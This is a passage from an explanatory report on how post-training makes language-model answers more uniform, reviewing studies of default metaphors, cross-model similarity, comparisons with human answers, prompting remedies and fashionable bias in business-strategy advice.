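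The quality term can counteract this. If raters judged the cautious answer better by 1.6β, the odds would return to 5 to 1, and at 3.2β the two answers would be equally likely. So if raters notice that an answer lacks an important condition and mark it down, that penalty could outweigh their taste for familiar text.

The power also applies to the exact wording of complete answers rather than to the opinions they express, so sharpening favours the most likely sentence, which may not express the most popular view. Suppose five stories in six contain bold advice, spread evenly across 100 wordings, while the rest all give cautious advice in the same stock sentence. Each bold wording then has a probability of 0.8%, against 17% for the cautious sentence. With an exponent of 2, the model would produce the cautious sentence 80% of the time.

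### How large the bias is

To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation above average in typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation below.

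That is good evidence that raters lean towards typical answers, but weaker evidence of why they do. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable, so some of α could reflect real differences in quality.

Putting the measured α straight into the formula creates a bigger problem, because the researchers measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, a value that *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports for one open model, the exponent would be about 1.03 instead of 6.7, which would raise the founders' 83% only to 84%.

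The effect on particular wordings could still be large, because the probabilities of two long answers can differ enormously. If one answer's tokens averaged 0.5 higher in log-probability than the other's, its odds would be multiplied by about 17. The formula gives a reason to expect sharpening, but we can't tell from the measured α how much the probability of a given piece of advice would change.

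Direct measurements show that answers become much less varied during post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* measured the diversity of answers from Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights whose developers published versions from several stages of training. On a scale where 100% means completely unrelated answers, diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference tuning.

### Whether the default answer is already in the base model

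If post-training mainly sharpens existing preferences, some version of the default answer should exist before it starts. Fortier and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The researchers first asked four open models 100 open-ended questions and compared their answers after each stage of post-training. The stages were training on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which raters preferred one. Each version of each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between its answers.

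| Model | After example answers | After preference pairs | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Answers were already very similar after training on example answers, before preference training began. The questions with the most uniform answers at that stage also tended to have the most uniform answers later, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. But the comparison leaves out the base models, which often don't answer a bare question, so it can't show how much similarity the example answers added. DPO, a preference-training method, also made a clear difference to the two Tülu models.

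The researchers then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights themselves, using 950 general examples and 30 that showed how to respond to a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 included the five test subjects (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that the model later often used for them. For four of the subjects, one image was still clearly the most common: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Metaphors for hope varied more. Because the examples had taught the model little beyond the format, Fortier and colleagues infer that these pairings came from pretraining.

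Next, they added a single metaphor for each subject and trained the model again. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the subject. The sixth most common image appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model did not learn to use metaphors based on food, such as time as a sandwich, even though the test used the same request as the training example.

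The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that training on example answers can amplify a default but not introduce one, which is too strong given their own experiment. Seven copies among about a thousand examples is a small number, and commercial developers train on far more examples.

A repeat of the experiment adjusted all of the model's weights, not just a small added set, and the food metaphors again never appeared in the answers. But the share of nostalgia metaphors that used a photograph fell from 79% to 32%, and the leading image for each of the other four subjects also became less common. One odd example per subject seems to have weakened the defaults without replacing them. The researchers doubt that more varied examples would do much to make answers less uniform, but this result gives some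 hope that they could help.

In their last test, the researchers had three base models complete a sentence about time. The models produced varied metaphors, from a rubber band to a worm. The researchers then put a cheerful assistant's opening ("Sure! Happy to help.") before the same sentence. With this opening, Llama called time a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76%. Answers about other subjects converged less, and the most common metaphor for nostalgia never exceeded 31% of answers.

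The prompts could also undo the effect. Llama compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of cases when three well-known metaphors preceded the request, but in only 29% when the three metaphors were less conventional. A chatbot's usual format may also draw out conventional answers, as the well-known metaphors did. The most common image could change with training, too. With the assistant's opening, the base model most often compared language to a bridge, but after training on examples it most often chose a map.

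### Common in the corpus, common in the answers?

In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often an image appeared in the pretraining corpus did not by itself predict which image became the default. They mention this result only briefly and give no full analysis of the corpus, so closer study could change it. If it holds, counting the pages that urge founders to quit is not enough to predict that a chatbot will give the same advice.

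*Verbalized Sampling* found a similar mismatch in a much simpler task, naming a US state. The researchers compared answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet with how often each state occurs as an answer in a public web corpus, a proxy for the companies' undisclosed training data. When asked directly, the models kept naming the same few states, and their answers had a KL divergence of 0.54 and 0.76 from the corpus. When asked to list all possible answers with a probability for each, they came closer to the corpus, with divergences of 0.14 and 0.15. The models had apparently learned roughly how common each answer was, but their direct answers didn't reflect it.

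Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, using five plain requests such as "Tell me a story." Of the 20,000 stories, 51% had a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

Human writers rarely use these words. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels and 4 times in the web fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining data. Hamilton and Mimno also searched Olmo 3's public post-training data. Of the 78,958 stories they found, 3,053 (3.8%) contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3% in the example answers, 8% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

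The likely source is a small part of a small dataset, but the number of stories doesn't explain the result. Fan fiction and adult material were much more common among the post-training stories, yet Olmo 3 doesn't usually write adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may favour the "safest" stories, those without copyrighted characters or sexual content, but leave this for later work. They didn't test whether the 3,053 stories cause the pattern by retraining the model without them.

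Something similar could happen with advice. An answer that offends nobody and brings the developer no complaints might become the default even if few people ever wrote it. Someone thinking of leaving a job might be told to "build up savings first and consult a professional", which is nearly the opposite of what successful founders tend to recommend. However, both studies of defaults tested creative writing, not advice.

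### Which stage narrows the answers

Fortier and colleagues trace uniform answers to pretraining, while other researchers blame preference tuning. *The Alignment Tax* tested one model before post-training and after each of two stages, collecting ten answers to each of 200 questions. In the base model, no question had all ten answers fall into a single group. That share rose to 1.5% after training on example answers and 4% after DPO, a form of preference tuning, so the paper calls DPO the primary driver. But the average number of distinct groups per question fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. The paper also grouped answers by shared words, so two answers that gave the same advice in different words counted as different.

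*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) best explains why such studies disagree. It compares three versions of Olmo 3 trained from the same base model on different data. The table shows the average change in diversity of meaning across 15 tasks, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
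|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the worked answers of just two other models and lost most of its diversity at that stage, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct's training on example answers started from the already narrowed Think model, used examples from more sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than it had from Think. A researcher who studied only Think would attribute the loss to the example answers, while one who studied only Instruct would attribute a good part of it to DPO.

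Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, 38% of the decline remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Nobody can separate out mistakes this way in advice on leaving a job, because there is no answer key. On questions about contested values, which are perhaps the closest to personal advice, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a range of views or incoherence.

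The results also depend on how diversity is measured. In creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuned models used more varied vocabulary while the meaning of their stories grew more alike. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted only differences that matter for the task, and reported that this kind of diversity didn't collapse during preference tuning and sometimes increased. Meta had already post-trained the version of Llama 3.1 that the experiment started from, so much of the narrowing may have happened before the measurements began.

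Most of these results would fit an explanation in which pretraining supplies the possible answers, and the post-training data determine which one becomes the default and how strongly it is favoured. Even a rare answer, like Elias, could become the default if later training favours it often enough. This explanation is still a guess. Researchers could test it for advice by training small models and separately varying the share of bold advice in the pretraining text, the example answers and the preferred answers. They would ask every version the same questions, including the base models in an assistant's format, and sort the replies by what they recommend. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single examples and that the effect of broad changes to the data is unknown.

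### What can widen the answers again

Training on varied human answers can reverse the narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues took four small post-trained models and trained them further on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as answers from two human respondents in three of the four models. With enough survey data, all four models came close to the human level. In a second test, on solutions to programming problems, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and further training moved both towards the human level.

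This works because the new data contain the full spread of answers. If typicality bias is at work, more ratings would not have the same effect, because a consistent preference doesn't average out. Skobelev and colleagues note that such effects persist however much preference data a developer collects.

Users can get more varied answers from a chatbot without retraining it by changing how they ask. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a prompt that requests several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human judges rated pairs of jokes 3.01 instead of 1.83, and pairs of poems 2.39 instead of 1.90. Factual accuracy and the refusal of harmful requests stayed about the same,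 but smaller models sometimes wrote worse answers.

The benefit may come from asking for several answers, not from asking for their probabilities. A request for a list of jokes scored 2.93 with the same judges, nearly as high as the request that included probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two approaches on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities, against 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, asking for probabilities worked slightly better. Someone who wants more than the default advice can probably just ask for several different recommendations.

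Forbidding the stock answer is less promising. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tried eight ways to stop 20 models from reusing the same names. When they banned the usual names, the models settled on new ones and repeated those, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A user who tells a chatbot not to say "follow your passion" might likewise get another cliché. In the same study, asking for several sets of names with probabilities and choosing among them cut repetition by 89%, and also tracking the names already used raised that to 95%.

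None of these methods removes survivorship bias. Even if one worked perfectly on the founders' stories, the share of bold advice would only fall from 96% back to 83%, the proportion among those who succeeded and wrote about it. The reader would see the cautious answer more often, but the experiences of the 1,000 founders who failed would still be missing from the text.

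## How similar the answers are, and compared with what

Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice can ask a second chatbot, but this helps only if the two can disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar different models' answers are. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The sampling settings, a temperature of 1 and a top-*p* of 0.9, allowed the answers to vary.

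For every model and request, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

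Rewording a request made little difference to how similar the answers were. In a test of 42 models on 30 requests, answers had an average similarity of 0.82 when the wording was the same and 0.78 when it differed. Two people asking the same question in their own words would therefore get much the same reply.

The paper's best-known example is a chart of 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. The dots form two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver", so the 25 models appear to have produced only two basic metaphors.

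### One common metaphor and many rare ones

In September 2026, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 9,000 new metaphors about 12 subjects from 15 more recent models. Jiang and colleagues also gave them the original answers from 43 models, so they could check the claim against the data it was based on.

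The chart was a poor guide because it shows only two dimensions of an embedding that has hundreds or more. In the new data, those two captured 25% to 41% of the variation among answers, and it took 60 to 110 dimensions to capture 90%. Three clustering methods that used far more of the embedding produced from 4 to 52 clusters per subject. The number depends heavily on the method, so it means little by itself, but it was never two.

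A more direct check used no embeddings. A language model read each metaphor about time and recorded what it compared time to.

| Time as | New answers, 15 models | Original answers, 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares overlap because some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 new answers that committed to one, 85% chose the river.

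"Two clusters" was therefore wrong, but the correction hardly makes the models look more original, because answers that use one metaphor nine times out of ten are more uniform than answers split about evenly between two. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not dispute the concentration, but they show that time was a favourable example. Its answers were the least varied of the 12 subjects when they compared each model with itself. They also argue that the rare metaphors matter for the remedy, because models already produce them in response to an ordinary request and a different prompt might bring them out more often.

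### What a similarity of 0.8 means

A score of 0.8 looks high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for randomly paired answers, partly because most of those pairs are answers to different requests. One answer might describe an invented religion and the other the effects of doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, whether models or people wrote them. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs "only a reference for the similarity scale".

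Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter comparison from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity was 0.72 for pairs they found by clustering embeddings for 50 requests, and 0.70 for pairs they found by having a language model label the ideas for 15 requests. Although the ideas differed, 32% of the pairs in the first set and 20% in the second had a similarity above 0.8.

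In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request passed the similarity threshold, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 or 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas, depending on the method. So models converge more than the shared request alone would explain, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

The stricter comparison is also limited, because it contains only answers from models. If all models share a way of writing, that style makes answers with different ideas more similar too. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so 80% of the time could be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

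### Models compared with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) uses human answers from OpenAssistant2, a public dataset for which volunteers wrote replies to assistant-style prompts. The researchers chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, with about three human replies each, and had 23 open models answer every prompt 50 times.

Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657 when they came from two people, 0.750 when they came from two different models, and 0.857 when one model answered twice. The fair comparison is between different models and different people. That gap is 0.093, less than half the 0.200 gap between a single model and different people. Different models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and the reverse was true in Basque.

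Models also wrote about four times as much as people, which could affect the scores. The finding that single models give repetitive answers still held when the researchers cut every reply to 500 characters, used two other embedding models, or counted shared four-character strings. They report the comparison between different models with only one embedding model, so that result is less secure.

This study and the reanalysis used the same embedding model, so their results can be roughly compared. Pairs of human answers had an average similarity of 0.657, lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 for model answers that Schaeffer and colleagues had classed as expressing different ideas. The prompts and languages differ, so the gap between these numbers is not a reliable measure, but its direction is what one would expect if models share a style. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also cites Wenger and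 Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after allowing for how the answers were structured.

Asking for a single word also avoids the problem of measuring similarity. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and hammer made up 95% of those for a tool. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers varied more in categories without an obvious first choice, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

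For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with those of people who had been asked to list examples in psychological studies. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but models named it in 3 of 828 answers.

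The human figures come from American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so the two tasks don't quite match. A more varied group of people would probably have widened the gap. One of the two exceptions is probably due to the sample, because 66% of the students named their own country when asked for a country, and a model has no country of its own.

Models that avoided the most common answer tended to give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison. Of 25 models whose reasoning stage can be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

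Deciding which sentences in an article matter most is closer to judging a situation than naming a tree is. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied this task in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*. Their human data were 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made on 120 web pages for their own purposes. Eighteen models ranked the sentences of the same pages by importance.

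When choosing 14 sentences from a typical page of 70, two readers had 4.1 choices in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Part of this overlap arises because both readers and models favour sentences of certain lengths and in certain positions. Beyond the overlap expected from these preferences, the readers shared 0.6 sentences and the two models shared 2.8.

The contrast is usually smaller than it was for that pair. After accounting for sentence position and length, the pair's agreement, as a share of the sentences chosen, was 5.1 times that of two readers. For the median pair of models the figure was 2.3 times, and the smallest models agreed with each other no more than people did. The method also favoured the models, because they supplied their top 14 sentences, whereas readers often marked more than 14 and the researchers drew 14 of those at random. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe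 put the two leading models through the same random draw, the gap between models and readers halved. Some gap remained except among the heaviest highlighters, where the random draw left neither models nor readers agreeing beyond chance.

The models were also instructed to rank by importance, while the readers had no instructions, so some of the models' agreement with one another may come from having the same goal. The study doesn't show that the models chose badly. The best models agreed with readers about as much as readers agreed with one another, and none agreed clearly more.

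### Similar content in different words

Two answers can be similar in what they recommend, how they phrase it or how they arrange it on the page. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026), Qiu and colleagues distinguished these kinds of similarity with 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They applied the measures to 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions, with at least 30 answers per model to each question.

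To put such different measures on one scale, they compared three average distances. D_intra is the distance between two answers by the same model to the same question. D_inter is the distance between answers by two different models to the same question. D_random is the distance between two answers drawn at random from all models and questions. The score is:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

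The score is 1 if a second model's answer is as close to the first model's answer as a repeat by the first model would be, and 0 if it is no closer than a random answer. By embedding distance, asking a second model adds little more than asking the first one again. The distance is 0.895 for a random answer, 0.176 for a different model's answer and 0.101 for a repeat by the same model. The score is therefore (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905, the highest of all 25 measures.

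The score for shared words and short phrases is only 0.341. The stock phrases models use to open and close their answers differ even more, scoring 0.115 and 0.101. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. A user who compares two chatbots may therefore notice the different wording and take the answers for two independent opinions.

Embeddings also overstate the agreement in content. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for how similar they were in meaning. The embedding score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for a measure that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Similarity between models is still high on the sentence-level measure, at 0.805.

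N also relies on the kind of random pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. If D_random came instead from answers that give different ideas in response to the same question, and was about 0.30, the score for embeddings would drop from 0.905 to 0.62. This is only an illustration, since 0.30 is a rounded value from another study with another embedding model, but it shows how much of a high score can come from the choice of reference. Qiu and colleagues advise reading N as a ranking of the measures, not as an absolute amount of similarity.

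### Whether models are becoming more alike

Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models, with one release from each in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In newer releases, answers from the same model were more alike, with the distance between them falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models mostly grew further apart, with the distance increasing on 14 of the 21 measures that changed.

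The content measures gave conflicting results. Between different models, embedding distance fell by 10%, which suggests that the models grew more alike, but sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. The models compared were small and their sizes varied from year to year, so the trend may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

Two of the studies with human comparisons included larger commercial models. Parikh found that newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave the most common one-word answers more often, while several of the latest Claude models gave them less often. Comparing small and large models separately showed no clear overall trend. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that, after accounting for sentence position and length, two models from 2024 agreed on 5.6% of the sentences they chose, and two from 2026 agreed on 17.8%. But their newer models were also more often large and commercial,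 and they could not separate these effects from the effect of age.

These results concern different tasks, so one can't combine them into a single trend. The evidence that a given model repeats itself more than its predecessor is stronger than the evidence that a second model offers less variety than it used to.

### Whether the answers are narrower than the source text

Comparing a model's output with people's answers does not show whether the output is less varied than the human text the model learned from. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "generative monoculture" for this loss of variety.

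One of its tests compared generated book reviews with reader reviews on Goodreads, which was very likely part of the training data. The average positivity of each book's reviews fell within a much narrower range for the generated reviews than for the human ones. The test did not involve advice, but if something similar happened there, good and bad plans would sound about equally promising.

Parikh tried a cruder comparison, with how often words occur in general text. In only 14 of 96 categories was the models' most common answer also the one that occurs most often in general text. A program that picked among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in that text would have given the models' most common answer 12% of the time, while the models gave it 63% of the time on average. But these frequencies count every use of a word, and most people who write "oak" are not answering a request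 to name a tree. The comparison therefore shows that word frequency doesn't explain the models' defaults, but it doesn't show how varied people's answers on the web are.

Public policy recommendations are much closer to advice. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin used 64 differently worded prompts to ask for a one-sentence answer giving the best or most promising solution to climate change. They compared base models from eight families with the post-trained versions, sampling 50 answers to each prompt and sorting the solutions into 48 topics.

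Post-training favoured technical solutions. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the larger post-trained models than in the smaller base models. Odds exaggerate the change when a topic is already common. For example, a topic that appeared in 30% of answers would now appear in about 95%, which is roughly three times as often. Alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became rarer. Nuclear power also became rarer, although the commercial models in the study mentioned it much more often.

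A second test covered solutions to poverty and homelessness. The odds of recommending retraining for work rose about 11-fold and those of recommending a universal basic income about 27-fold, while the odds of recommending reform of landlords' practices fell about 22-fold. As the answers narrowed, they therefore shifted towards some solutions and away from others, which an overall diversity score would not have shown. The shift is also hard to describe as a preference for safe or conventional ideas, since a universal basic income is neither.

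The researchers used base models as a substitute for the training text, but these models also produce irrelevant text, so the researchers counted only phrases that named a solution. The prompts asked for one best answer. A model that has learned to follow instructions should respond with its first choice, but it may be able to list many others if asked.

### Asking for variety

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the original evidence and also tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to work out what most models would say and then do something else. All five made the embeddings more varied, and with the poet prompt one measure of variety rose from 44 to 120.

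The ideas themselves changed less. With the strongest prompts, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. The share of answers that the classifier couldn't place roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%, and these may include new ideas as well as vague answers. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

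Asking for something unusual can also produce a new default answer, much as banning the usual character names did. In an earlier round of Parikh's census, 44 models answered the prompt "Name an unusual fruit". They gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the ordinary prompt, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%.

The climate study tested a prompt that made commercial models brainstorm very different solutions before choosing one. The prompt brought back some neglected topics, but most answers still left out alternative economic systems, and clean transport appeared less often. Answers from ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, stayed closer to the variety of the base models.

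### How far this applies to advice

Advice was a small part of most of these tests. Jiang and colleagues drew their 100 requests from a set of about 26,000, of which 58% involved creative writing, 11% recommendations, 4.1% personal advice and 2.2% help with a decision. Some requests fell into more than one category. Their examples include a teacher asking for a tip on being better organised and someone asking for one on managing coworkers. The headline similarity scores combine answers to such requests with slogans, jokes and stories.

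Metaphors and one-word answers show how strongly a model favours its first choice, but they leave out what makes advice difficult. A metaphor such as "time is a river" doesn't leave anyone worse off. Choosing the important sentences in an article is closer to giving advice, because an adviser also has to decide what matters. The policy prompts are closer still, since they ask for one course of action among many. But even these prompts leave out personal circumstances, which mainly determine whether someone should leave a job.

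Sometimes answers should be similar. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that generated programs used fewer kinds of algorithm than human-written ones, but were more often correct and efficient. Programmers mostly want correct, efficient code, although the paper warns that widespread use of the same code could spread the same security flaws. Likewise, every model should tell a founder who asks about personally guaranteeing a loan that they would have to repay it if the company couldn't.

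Agreement between chatbots is harmful when the shared answer is wrong for the person asking. Suppose each of three chatbots has a 20% chance of giving a particular founder bad advice. All three will be wrong 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes, and the founder will then hear the bad advice confirmed twice. Real models are somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell where from similarity scores, because they don't record which answers were mistakes.

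Answers can be worded similarly and still give well-tailored advice. If every model replies by asking about savings, dependants and paying customers, the replies will look almost identical, yet they could lead a single person with savings and a parent with a mortgage to opposite decisions. A useful test would describe many such people in detail to a range of models and to experienced human advisers, and record only what each one recommends. Recommendations should differ between the people described. If the models agreed with one another about the same person much more than the human advisers did, that would be a better reason for concern than similar wording.

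## Whether models recommend what is fashionable

One study of business strategy did vary the circumstances and record what the models recommended. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, March 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina reported that models chose the same fashionable strategies for almost any company. The researchers call this preference for "buzzy ideas over reasoned solutions" trendslop. Their study described companies instead of people and had no human advisers for comparison.

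Seven models, two of them from OpenAI, chose between two options in each of seven trade-offs, 50 times each. The trade-offs were exploring new markets or exploiting existing ones, central or local control, short-term or long-term results, competing or collaborating with rivals, radical or incremental innovation, a distinctive product (differentiation) or a cheap standard one, and replacing workers with technology (automation) or supporting them with it (augmentation). The models leaned the same way on most of these and clearly split only on whether to explore or exploit. They overwhelmingly chose differentiation over low cost, and they preferred augmentation to automation and long-term results to short-term ones.

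### Changing the prompt and the company

The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5 in which they reversed the order of the options, told the model that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. None of these changes reduced its preference for differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%. On the other five trade-offs, the answers typically shifted by 22%, sometimes towards the model's usual choice and sometimes away from it. Most of that shift came from reversing the order of the options, which made the usual answer 19% less likely. If the comparison of seven models always listed the options in the same order, some of their agreement on those five trade-offs may come from a shared tendency to choose an option because of its position.

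Another 15,000 or more trials varied the company, which could be a startup, a bank, a healthcare organisation, a non-profit, a traditional construction company or a Chinese firm. The description ranged from just the industry to a detailed account. Adding context moved the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. Romasanta and colleagues conclude that a model's advice can sound tailored while steering everyone towards the same few ideas.

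An average shift can't show whether the advice suits each company. Suppose a model recommends differentiation to ten companies. When given full descriptions, it changes its answer for only one, a discount retailer, and recommends competing on price. The average shift is 10 percentage points, and the advice may be right for all ten. The average would also be 10 points if the answers for every company shifted by 10 points for no good reason. Results for each company would distinguish these cases. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes the magazine article as a summary of the research, but no full paper with the prompts and detailed results appears to be public.

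### The hybrid trap and the proposed remedies

When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as a distinctive product and the lowest costs. They call this the hybrid trap. A shop known for personal service needs enough staff to spend time with each customer, which a shop with the lowest prices can't afford. Strategy scholars have long warned that a company that tries to do both gets "stuck in the middle".

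Some of the pairs conflict much less than that. A large manufacturer can improve its current products every year while a separate laboratory works on something radically new, and management scholars have an established term, ambidexterity, for combining exploration with exploitation. The hybrid answers also make the main result harder to apply to ordinary use. Managers who ask a chatbot an open question don't usually forbid it to combine options, so they may well get a blend instead of the one-sided answers that the forced choices produced.

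The article advises managers to use models to widen the range of options but to make the choice themselves. It recommends asking for the strongest case for whatever the model tends to neglect, such as low cost, discussing each option in a separate prompt so that the model can't blend them, and keeping records, because a new version of a model may have different biases. These precautions are sensible, but the article reports no test of whether they improve decisions, and asking for pros and cons was among the changes that hardly affected the two most persistent preferences. Another suggestion is to ask for examples of both companies that succeeded with each option and companies that failed. This addresses survivorship bias directly, although a model can only draw on failures that somebody wrote about.

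### Business writing, pleasant words or post-training

Romasanta and colleagues blame the training data. They argue that the web has a lot of startup culture and advice to find a "unique value proposition", and fewer posts about companies such as Walmart and Costco, which grew through low costs. This is plausible, but they didn't count the posts or train models on different mixtures of them.

They also suggest that models choose words with pleasant associations. "Augmentation" and "collaboration" sound good in almost any context, while "commoditization", their label for the low-cost option, does not. This is a separate explanation, which could be tested by renaming the options. If the label is the problem, models should choose "offer customers the lowest prices" more often than "commoditization". The article also describes the low-cost option as accepting "price-taker status", meaning that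 the company must sell at the market price. Few managers would choose that, and it poorly describes a low-cost company such as Walmart.

Models tend to choose flattering answers in at least one other setting, personality questionnaires. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* describes an experiment in which older models' answers moved towards those of a respectable person, such as being more conscientious and less neurotic, once they had been given 20 questions. But describing oneself favourably is different from advising a company, and the tendency could come from web text or from post-training.

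*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested the effect of post-training by comparing a small Llama model before and after it. Each of 20 business scenarios offered one option that put a value such as safety, honesty or privacy first, and another that was more commercial. In one scenario, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or carry on and monitor it. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and checked whether the model's majority choice switched to the commercial option.

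| Model | Preferred the scrupulous option | Pressure reversed that preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10 of 20 scenarios | 20 of 30 attempts |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

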